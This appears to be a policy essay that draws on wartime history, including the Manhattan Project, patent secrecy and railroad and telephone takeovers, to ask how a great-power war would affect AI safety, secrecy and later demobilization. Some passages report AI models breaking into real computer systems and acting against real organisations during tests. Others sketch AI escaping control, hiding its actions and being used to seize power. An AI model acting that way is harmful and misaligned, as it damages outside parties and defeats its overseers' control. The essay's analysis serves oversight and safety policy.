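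Democracies treated people this way too. In the 1950s and 1960s, American miners, many of them Navajo, dug uranium for the government's weapons in badly ventilated tunnels. Doctors already had good evidence that miners in such conditions got lung cancer, but the federal government set no enforceable limit on their exposure until 1967, and hundreds of miners died.

Safety standards can collapse without war or dictatorship if the goal is urgent and workers have little power to object. War makes the goal more urgent and objections harder to raise, but a tense peace can do the same.

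### Which hazards did the programs guard against?

The table compares the American cases. The second column is a rough judgment, made with the benefit of hindsight.

| Hazard | Threat to the program's own purpose | Care taken beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the atmosphere | Total | High | None |
| Anthrax escaping from Vigo | High | High | Plant never made anthrax |
| Infections at Camp Detrick | Moderate | High, with gaps | 60 wartime infections |
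| Virus in the yellow fever vaccine | Moderate | Low | Tens of thousands of soldiers ill |
| Brittle welded ships | Moderate | Low | Eight ships lost |
| Experiments on plutonium cores by hand | Moderate | Low | Two deaths, both after the fighting |
| Iodine from Hanford | Low | Low | Neighbors exposed |
| Trinity fallout | Low | Low | Probably several hundred cancers |
| Plutonium injections | None | Almost none for the patients | 18 people injected |

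The proposed pattern holds at the top and bottom of the table, but not in the middle. The vaccine that made soldiers sick and the ships that sank plainly hurt the war effort, yet nobody prevented the harm. Both problems were corrected quickly once the damage was obvious. The people at the bottom of the table waited decades for the government to admit what it had done, and some died before it did.

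These nine well-known cases suggest that whether war lowers standards in general is too crude a question. The official radiation limit stayed the same, but Hanford's neighbors and the ranchers near Trinity bore risks that a slower program could have reduced. Nine cases can't establish a rule, however, and historians remember disasters better than factories where nothing happened.

### What carries over to AI

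A wartime government would have a strong reason to worry about losing control of its AI, because an AI that escaped its control would defeat the purpose of building it. Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which suggests that even people in a desperate race may check for a disaster of this kind. But Hans Bethe could use known physics to put a limit on that danger, and nobody can yet do the same for a very capable AI. Developers have to rely mostly on testing, which is slower and often gives unclear answers.

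Vigo's method of testing with a harmless germ would also be hard to copy for AI. The germ was a good stand-in for anthrax because it leaked through the same holes. Testing a weaker AI model is less informative because a stronger one may have dangerous abilities that the weaker one lacks, including the ability to hide what it is doing.

Fixing faults after deployment should work for cheap drones, as it did for the ships. The vaccine is a better comparison for faults that stay hidden, because most of the harm was already done by the time the first soldiers developed jaundice. Even so, the Army could withdraw the bad batches, and most of the patients recovered. If the first clear sign of a fault in an AI were a successful attempt to escape control, it might be too late to withdraw the system.

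None of these American programs faced the hardest case, a known hazard that could destroy the program and could be reduced only by giving up months of a close race. The Manhattan Project's physicists got a reassuring answer about their hazard without slowing down, and Vigo's engineers were testing a weapon that nobody urgently needed.

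## Wartime secrecy and whether it ended with the war

Secrecy added to the harm in several of these programs, including Camp Detrick and the Trinity test. It does more lasting damage when it continues after the war. After 1945 the American government lifted most of its secrecy over ordinary inventions within months, but it has kept the design of nuclear weapons secret ever since. AI resembles both ordinary inventions and nuclear weapons, so after a great-power war, AI models would probably go back on sale long before the public could see the evidence about their dangers.

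### How physicists came to censor themselves

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists rather than generals. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made a chain reaction much more plausible. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard, by then in New York, tried to get physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Under his plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would hold them back and the laboratories would exchange copies privately.

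Enrico Fermi at first opposed secrecy because he thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Leading British physicists also agreed to secrecy, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. In April 1939 his group published its estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

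One refusal had defeated the plan, but attitudes changed once war began. French, British and German scientists stopped publishing on fission in the autumn of 1939. In June 1940, as France was falling, the American physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him any papers on fission so that a committee of physicists could decide which to withhold. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but the country was now "in many respects essentially on a war basis".

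The United States did not enter the war for another 18 months, and no law required anyone to take part in the review. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's history, says the review was very successful, and that it soon had almost nothing to do because most physicists had gone into war work. AI labs could likewise stop publishing before their country was at war and without an order.

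### Compartmentalization

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army from September 1942, went much further. His main rule was compartmentalization, which he described in his memoirs as each man knowing "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Robert Oppenheimer won a partial exception for Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the whole project at a weekly meeting. Edward Condon, the laboratory's associate director, still resigned after about six weeks, largely over security rules. Szilard later blamed compartmentalization for delaying the bomb by about 18 months.

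Secrecy could also be dangerous. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, staff knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed. They did not know that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons down. A physicist visiting from Los Alamos noticed that they were storing the solution unsafely, and Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to fix the problem. Feynman recalled in a 1975 talk that he had to tell the officers in charge that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers there learned the physics. The officers agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

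This is one man's story, told 30 years later, but the problem it describes is general. The plant's staff did not understand the hazard, and the people who did understand it did not know what the plant was doing. A military unit running a frontier model could be in the same position as the staff if it could not see the developer's records of how the model misbehaved in training.

### The Smyth Report and Restricted Data

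On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released Princeton physicist Henry Smyth's history of the bomb project, soon known as the Smyth Report. It explained the basic physics and described the factories, but revealed little about the engineering or the design of the bomb. Groves wanted it published partly as a security measure, because it showed scientists exactly what they could now discuss. In his foreword, he threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more without permission. In early 1946, a Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian.

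Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, traces how the rest of the secrecy became permanent, though many scientists had expected it to fade with the war. The first version of Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information". After the press reported in February 1946 that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, the senators rewrote the section as "Control of Information".

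The resulting Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed that August, created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone thinks of it, arguably even if that person has never worked for the government. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

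### Eleven thousand secret patents

Wartime secrecy over other inventions ended very differently. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies a program that let the US Patent Office withhold patents and forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, covering inventions from radar to synthetic materials.

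The secrecy orders were much easier to impose than to lift. Four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to make an invention secret. All four had to agree before an order was lifted, which could take two to six months. An official at the time described a natural tendency to play it safe and leave orders in place.

On August 30, 1945, the agencies reversed this default by agreeing to lift every order on November 30 unless an agency specifically asked to keep it. By the end of the year, about 93% of the orders were no longer in force. Fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

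The program still did lasting harm. Firms that had received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, a shift Gross could detect until at least 1960, and some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. Firms without wartime research contracts suffered most, and large firms suffered less. Later inventors were less likely to build on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports, from an earlier version of the study, that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940, which could have stayed secret for five years. Citations are only a rough measure of influence, and the inventions of 1940 and 1945 may have differed in other ways.

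Congress made the power to keep patents secret permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, during the Korean War, but added a right of appeal and a one-year limit on each secrecy order. Agencies can renew the orders, and often do. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued only 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000. Yet the Federation of American Scientists counted about 6,000 orders in force in 2022, more than half as many as the government issued during the Second World War. The one-year limit evidently does little to end secrecy if the agency that wants an order also decides whether to renew it.

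### Why did nuclear secrecy last?

Nuclear secrecy may have outlasted the war because the knowledge was so dangerous, because the Soviet Union became a new rival, because a permanent agency guarded that knowledge, or because few businesses wanted it. Reactors and cryptography are two more cases for comparison.

| Knowledge | Danger if it spread | Permanent guardian | Commercial demand | What happened |
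|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Extreme | Atomic Energy Commission | None | Still secret |
| Nuclear power reactors | High | Atomic Energy Commission | Strong by the 1950s | Largely open from 1955 |
| Radar and synthetic materials | Moderate | None of their own | Strong | Mostly open within months |
| Cryptography | Moderate | National Security Agency (NSA) | Weak until the 1970s | Tightly controlled until the 1990s |

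After the war, officials at first kept nuclear knowledge secret because it was dangerous. They exempted nuclear patents from the mass release in the autumn of 1945, before the Canadian spy scandal and the creation of the Atomic Energy Commission. The new rivalry with the Soviet Union then made the secrecy stricter and helped Congress extend it. But rivalry can't explain why officials treated nuclear weapons differently from radar, which the Soviets also wanted.

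Commercial demand seems to have been the strongest force against secrecy. In 1945, government contractors worried that foreign companies would reach world markets first while their own inventions stayed secret. The Atomic Energy Commission kept secrets about both reactors and bombs, but it released a great deal about reactors once President Eisenhower and American companies wanted a nuclear power industry, so having a permanent agency doesn't explain why some secrecy outlasted the war either. Cryptography was far less dangerous than a bomb, but it stayed closed for decades because governments were almost the only serious customers. Controls on cryptography weakened after banks and internet companies needed it.

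Four cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly, but they suggest that a dangerous technology with a large market will become partly open, as nuclear power did. Frontier AI has a very large market, so companies would press hard for permission to sell their models again.

AI companies would have little commercial reason to press for the release of the research behind their models or the records of what had gone wrong with them. A secrecy order in 1943 could stop a company from selling its invention or defending its patent. An AI company can sell access to a model while keeping its methods secret, and most already do. Gross points out that firms that already rely on secrecy may gain from compulsory secrecy if it holds back their competitors.

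### What secrecy kept from the enemy

Some wartime secrets were worth keeping. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia University persuaded him to hold it back. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and tried to build a reactor with heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany never put anything like the American effort into a bomb, so its program would probably have failed anyway.

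Patent secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross found that new technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war.

Secrecy mostly failed against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that those countries must be working on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

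Fuchs and Hall worked where compartmentalization was loosest, which is some evidence for Groves's approach. But secrecy may exclude critics more reliably than spies, because espionage needs only one well-placed source, while scientific criticism needs many people who can see the same evidence and argue about it.

The case for secrecy in AI is strongest for model weights and for methods that would let many more people build dangerous systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict some research even in peacetime, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from terrorists. The difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium probably helped more, and the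 shortage of AI chips might be a similar barrier.

Developers can keep weights secret without hiding how a model behaves. Computer security experts have long argued that a system should stay safe even if attackers know how it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that their field has become more open over industry's objections, apparently without crippling the industry. The comparison has limits, because developers can fix a flaw in ordinary software once they know about it, but they may not know how to fix one in a frontier model. Publishing a reliable way to make a model ignore its safeguards could therefore help attackers for months.

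### Publishing safety research

AI companies learn about safety from each other mostly by reading what the others publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Researchers therefore study rival companies' papers and risk reports to see how they train and monitor their models, though these rarely give enough detail. Publication also lets outside scientists take part, and they have less to gain from moving fast.

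A wartime government could cut off much of this without a new law. It could write secrecy into its contracts with the labs, or journals and companies could agree to a review like Breit's. Forcing independent researchers to keep quiet would be harder. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of private AI research as a prior restraint on speech, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Courts have never fully tested the "born secret" rule in this way. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar information.

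### Outside evaluation

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a company may withhold even in peacetime. Anthropic redacted key evidence from the assessment of its acceleration, but METR still had the right to say so and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kind of evidence was missing.

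In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

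Anthropic was more open about whether its models might misbehave. It had the right to veto or redact Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot study of four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. So the companies seem most protective of evidence about how fast they are progressing, which is also what an enemy would most want to know.

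In a war, a government could make this evidence a military secret and forbid METR even to mention it. The government could still give cleared evaluators full access, perhaps more than METR gets now. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the unredacted report, and it still could in a secret session. But outsiders could no longer check whether the evaluators had done their job well, and Cotra considers such checks one of the main benefits of publishing the evidence.

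### Incident reports

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an account of tests in which an Anthropic model acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 test runs. The company released its analysis alongside an independent one by the institute.

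Outside review had already helped uncover another case. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

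Secrecy about accidents can be fatal. In 1975 fuel melted in a Soviet power reactor near Leningrad, exposing dangerous flaws in the design. That plant belonged to the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons. Chernobyl had reactors of the same type but belonged to a different ministry, and its operators never got a proper account of the accident before one of their own reactors exploded in 1986. Two AI labs doing classified work for different branches of the armed forces could likewise fail to warn each other.

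### Whistleblowing

The secrecy Szilard had campaigned for eventually restricted his own speech. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering detailed public terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish it that August, the Army classified it.

An AI researcher who resigns and publicly describes a danger today risks a lawsuit, but could go to prison if the information were classified. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project have a dissent process that is required to resolve complaints rather than merely record them, with a representative who keeps the employee's name secret. The proposal would also give legal protection to employees who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, an easier test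 to meet than the current "substantial and specific danger". These protections would help, but compartmentalization would weaken them, because someone who sees only one part of a project may not have enough evidence to form a reasonable belief about the whole.

### Exchanges with rival states

Most military secrets are worth keeping because an enemy would use them to fight better. Keeping secret the measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, for example, made a German bomb less likely. A safety method is different if it prevents a disaster that would hurt both sides. Hiding a way to detect that an AI is deceiving its developers might leave a rival's AI just as powerful and more dangerous.

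Governments have sometimes acted on this reasoning. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton gave a public speech about the electronic locks that the United States was putting on its nuclear weapons. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install similar locks. He could describe the purpose of a lock without revealing how to build a better warhead. AI safety research is often harder to separate from capabilities research, since a method that makes a model follow its developers' instructions more reliably also makes the model a better weapon.

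## Whether governments gave up control after past wars

After both world wars, the American government returned or sold most of the industries it had taken over, often within two years, but it kept its new weapons programs for much longer. AI companies would therefore have a good chance of regaining their independence after a great-power war, though this would not undo what happened during the war.

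### Railroads

President Wilson took control of the railroads at the end of December 1917, after war traffic had jammed the lines to the eastern ports. In March, the U.S. Congress (1918) passed the Federal Control Act, declaring it emergency legislation that did not settle who should own the railroads in future. Federal control could last at most 21 months after the president proclaimed that ratifications of a peace treaty had been exchanged.

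A few weeks after the armistice, William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, asked Congress to extend federal control until January 1924. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, sees some merit in this, since five years of peace would have been a fair test of running the railroads as one system. But the public was tired of wartime controls and did not support the proposal. The railroad unions wanted to go further with the Plumb Plan, named after their lawyer, under which the government would have bought the railroads and let representatives of the public, the managers and the workers run them. Railroad executives, investors and business groups proposed various forms of private operation, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, advised against government ownership for the time being.

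Wilson returned the railroads on March 1, 1920, before the time limit required it. The Senate had refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not exchange ratifications of a separate peace with Germany until November 1921, so federal control could arguably have lasted until August 1923.

But the railroads did not regain their old freedom. In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress gave the commission new powers over minimum rates, mergers and the sale of railroad securities. Dixon notes that even the companies mostly approved of stronger regulation, because they had just lived through the alternative of government operation.

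### Telephones and telegraphs

The government took over the telephone and telegraph companies on July 31, 1918, 15 weeks before the fighting stopped, so most of its year in control came after the armistice. Postmaster General Albert Burleson ran the system and wanted to keep it. On November 29, he wrote to the president and enclosed a paper with reasons for government ownership (*AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson*, 1918). Two weeks later, the chairman of the House postal committee proposed letting Burleson negotiate to buy the lines.

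*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how Burleson then lost almost all his allies. Supporters of government ownership had expected lower prices, but he approved rate increases worth about $50 million. He overrode the state commissions that normally set local rates. The commissions won injunctions in ten states, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in June 1919. When telephone operators in New England walked out that April, he told them that government workers had no right to strike.

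By the summer, AT&T, the smaller telephone companies, the state regulators and the unions all wanted the lines returned to private control, for different reasons. On July 11 Wilson signed the act needed to end government control, and the government gave up the lines at midnight on July 31.

AT&T benefited from the year of government control. The act left Burleson's rate increases in force for up to four more months. The company also kept a charge for connecting new customers, which Burleson had introduced to save scarce labor and materials during the war. His policy of merging competing telephone companies helped AT&T regain its dominance. Owners who want their property back may still want to keep the benefits they gained under government control.

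### The Navy's radio monopoly

The US Navy took over the country's radio stations on April 7, 1917, the day after the United States entered World War I. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, had already wanted a government monopoly on radio traffic between ships and shore, and *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how he used the war to get one. The Navy bought the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and the coastal stations of American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company. The New York Herald (1918) reported that by December 1918 the Navy owned all but 16 of the commercial shore stations.

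That month Daniels asked a House committee to make the arrangement permanent. One congressman rebuked him for spending public money on a takeover the committee had already declined to support. Private radio companies, equipment makers and the Radio Club of America testified against the bill, according to the newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to shelve the bill.

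Private owners got their remaining stations back on March 1, 1920. The Navy kept the ones it had bought, and Congress let it carry commercial messages where private service was inadequate. By then most Navy officials had given up on a Navy monopoly and were promoting a strong American-owned company instead. General Electric bought American Marconi from its British owner in 1919 and built the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) around it.

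### Wartime research bodies

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to do much of America's weapons research in the Second World War. Officials expected it to close when the war ended, and the armed services worried about losing the scientists. In November 1944, the secretaries of war and the Navy asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a board that would continue the research, according to the academy's *The Postwar Organization of Science*.

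Frank Jewett, the academy's president, agreed, but he didn't want Congress to rush into creating a permanent agency, which would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate". The White House budget director worried that a board run by a private academy would answer to nobody in government. In March 1945 he persuaded President Roosevelt to forbid the services to fund it.

Bush wanted the OSRD to close, partly because he thought its absence would make people see the need for a peacetime science agency. He overrode colleagues who disagreed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. President Truman's *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (1947) abolished it, effective December 31, 1947. The government continued the work, however, through new sponsors for the office's contracts, including the Office of Naval Research and the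 Atomic Energy Commission. A 1947 letter from Truman to Bush, held in the Truman Library, shows that Bush had agreed to lead a new board that coordinated military research.

The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar under an OSRD contract, closed even faster, at the end of 1945, four months after Japan's surrender. It had nearly 4,000 staff at its peak. Most of its scientists were on leave from universities and wanted to return to their own research. They wrote up what they had learned in 28 volumes that anyone could buy. Some stayed at MIT in a new electronics laboratory, which also had military funding. In 1951, after the first Soviet atomic test and during the Korean War, MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defense, much of it with radar.

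### Government factories and synthetic rubber

Congress began planning the sale of government-built factories before World War II was over. The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 required officials to discourage monopoly when selling the factories. Officials sold or leased many of the aluminum plants to Reynolds and Kaiser to create competition for Alcoa, which had been the only American producer of new aluminum until 1941.

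The government took much longer to give up control of synthetic rubber. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off most of America's natural rubber, so the government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants, which private companies ran for it. After the war, Congress was reluctant to depend on Asian rubber again, so the Rubber Act of 1948 kept a large part of the industry in government hands and required manufacturers to use some synthetic rubber. The Korean War then made rubber scarce and further delayed the sale of the plants.

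Congress set up a commission in 1953 to sell the government's wartime synthetic rubber plants. Most were sold in 1955, almost ten years after the war ended, despite willing buyers and a large civilian market. The government had built the plants itself, so no earlier owner was demanding them back. Some members of Congress objected to the sale because a few big oil and tire companies would control the supply.

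### Atomic energy under civilian control

In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced an atomic energy bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission and allowed military officers to serve on it or to run its daily work. General Groves and Vannevar Bush supported the bill. Many younger scientists from the wartime laboratories feared permanent military control and went to Washington to lobby against the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put full-time civilians in charge.

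Congress passed McMahon's bill after senators added a committee through which the armed services could give their views and appeal decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947. But the government kept its monopoly on nuclear materials and most of the wartime secrecy, and the commission's main job was still to make bombs. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 299 in 1950 and more than 1,100 in 1953.

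Civilian control made some difference. In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisory committee, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later, largely because the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb. The scientists had a formal way to object, which they had mostly lacked during the war, but no power to stop the program.

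A civilian agency could take over a wartime AI project and keep nearly all of its military aims, so civilian control would not necessarily end militarization.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

The American germ weapons program shrank after 1945, and the drug company Pfizer leased the Vigo plant to make antibiotics. But research continued at Camp Detrick, and during the Korean War the Army began building a new production plant in Arkansas.

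President Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, and extended the ban to toxins three months later. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had pushed for a review of the program, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to use such weapons. The review convinced Nixon that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. The program was also becoming an embarrassment. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and protests over chemical warfare in Vietnam had drawn attention to germ weapons too.

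The Army destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, and cancer researchers moved into some of Fort Detrick's buildings. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own program. So a great power can give up a weapon while it has a dangerous rival, but Nixon's government thought it could do without the weapons it gave up.

### Why governments let go

The cases suggest several conditions that help. The judgments in the last three columns are rough.

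| Program | From the end of fighting to release | Owners or buyers pressing for it | Civilian market | New military rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | 4 months | None | Some | Not yet clear |
| Telephones and telegraphs | 9 months | Strong | Strong | No |
| Railroads | 16 months | Strong | Strong | No |
| Private radio stations | 16 months | Strong | Growing | No |
| OSRD | 28 months | None | None | Yes |
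| Synthetic rubber plants | Almost 10 years | Some | Strong | Yes |
| Biological weapons | 24 years | None | None | Yes |
| Atomic weapons | Never | None | None | Yes |

Pressure from owners and markets explains the First World War cases well, but the pressure to close the research bodies came from the people who worked in them. Bush wanted his office to be temporary, and the radar scientists had jobs to go back to. The new rivalry with the Soviet Union probably explains why so much of the research continued under other names, and it clearly slowed the sale of the rubber plants.

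The war's clear end also made it harder for governments to keep control. After Germany and Japan surrendered, officials could hardly justify emergency powers as necessary to defeat them.

Expiry dates are probably a weaker check on wartime powers than they look. Officials who want to keep control must justify an extension, which McAdoo and Burleson both failed to do. But the railroad deadline depended on a treaty that the Senate rejected, and Congress can always extend a deadline, as it has repeatedly done with the Defense Production Act.

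These cases also overstate how readily governments give up control. All of them come from the United States, which won both wars without an invasion of its mainland. People remember the railroads and telephones partly because the government gave them back, and powers that quietly became permanent no longer look like wartime measures.

The British government took control of the railroads in both world wars. It returned them to their owners in 1921, but after the Second World War a newly elected Labour government nationalized them, effective January 1948. The owners had wanted them back both times. The outcomes differed mainly because the politics had changed, and nobody can know who will be in power when the next great-power war ends.

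### Would a government let go of AI?

Some of these conditions would favor AI companies even more than they favored AT&T. The companies have rich investors, and their customers include much of the economy. If a government used most of the country's AI chips for the war, the banks, hospitals and software companies that had gone without would press it to release them. Soft nationalization would also leave the companies in private hands, so officials would need only to end contracts and orders rather than return property.

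But the owners would press to get back their chips, their customers and the right to sell their best models. They might be less eager to bring back outside testing, and might want to keep wartime subsidies and protection from lawsuits, as AT&T kept its connection charge. In 1919 state regulators also wanted the old rules back, for their own reasons. California and the European Union would be in a similar position with AI, but they would probably be weaker than the companies.

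The railroads suggest a better outcome, because Congress returned them to their owners with stricter regulation than before, using ideas that had been discussed for years without result. Congress might do the same for AI if an accident during the war frightened voters, or if officials learned how much the labs had been hiding. The RCA case suggests a less welcome change, in which AI companies regain their independence but are barred from having foreign investors or hiring researchers born in certain countries.

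A war between nuclear powers might not have a clear end. Neither side could easily force the other to surrender, so a war over Taiwan might stop with a ceasefire, as the Korean War did in 1953. American troops are still in South Korea. To keep wartime AI powers from lasting indefinitely, Congress could make them expire on a set date rather than when a peace treaty is signed, though it could still extend them.

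Of the conditions for giving up wartime control, the absence of a new rival is the one least likely to hold for AI. After 1945 the Allies could ban nuclear research in Germany and Japan because they occupied both countries. Nobody is likely to occupy China or the United States. An undefeated rival would keep its labs and knowledge, and even a defeated one might continue its AI work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons after signing a treaty banning them. If American leaders expected this, they would have a strong argument for keeping AI on a war footing.

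An AI lab would also change more during a war than the railroads did. The trains that went back to their owners in 1920 were much the same as those of 1917, only more worn, but an AI lab would come out of a war with far more capable models. It could delete a model it considered too dangerous, but its researchers would still know how to train another, and competitors would be close behind. Returning the lab to private hands might then restart a commercial race from a much more dangerous point.

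### Demobilization could come too late

AI could advance a great deal during a four-year war. If the length of the tasks AI models can do kept doubling every four months, as in METR's original measurements, it would double 12 times during the war and grow about 4,000-fold. In a war over Taiwan, a chip shortage might stretch a year's progress to 20 months, which would reduce this to about seven doublings, or roughly 150-fold growth. Neither number is a forecast, since the trend could end long before the war does, and a model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous to the same degree. But even the slower growth would probably take AI well past today's models before anyone began to demobilize.

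The delay in returning control after a war matters too. The railroads went back to their owners 16 months after the armistice, which seemed reasonably quick at the time. At METR's peacetime rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double four more times in 16 months, a 16-fold increase.

Some consequences can't be reversed. If developers lost control of a superintelligence during a war, or a small group used one to seize power, there might be no government left that could return the labs. Suppose, for illustration, that reckless development carried a 0.5% chance of such a disaster each month. The chance over a four-year war would be 1 − 0.995^48, or about 21%. It would rise to about 25% if the recklessness continued for nine months after the war, as government control of the telephones did, and to about 32% if it continued for 28 months, as the OSRD did. Demobilizing quickly would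 be well worth doing, but even doing it on the day the fighting stopped would not reduce the 21% risk from the war years.

The precedents are more reassuring if the war is short and ends before anyone can build such systems. The government could then return the labs, and Congress could restore or strengthen the safety rules in time for them to matter.
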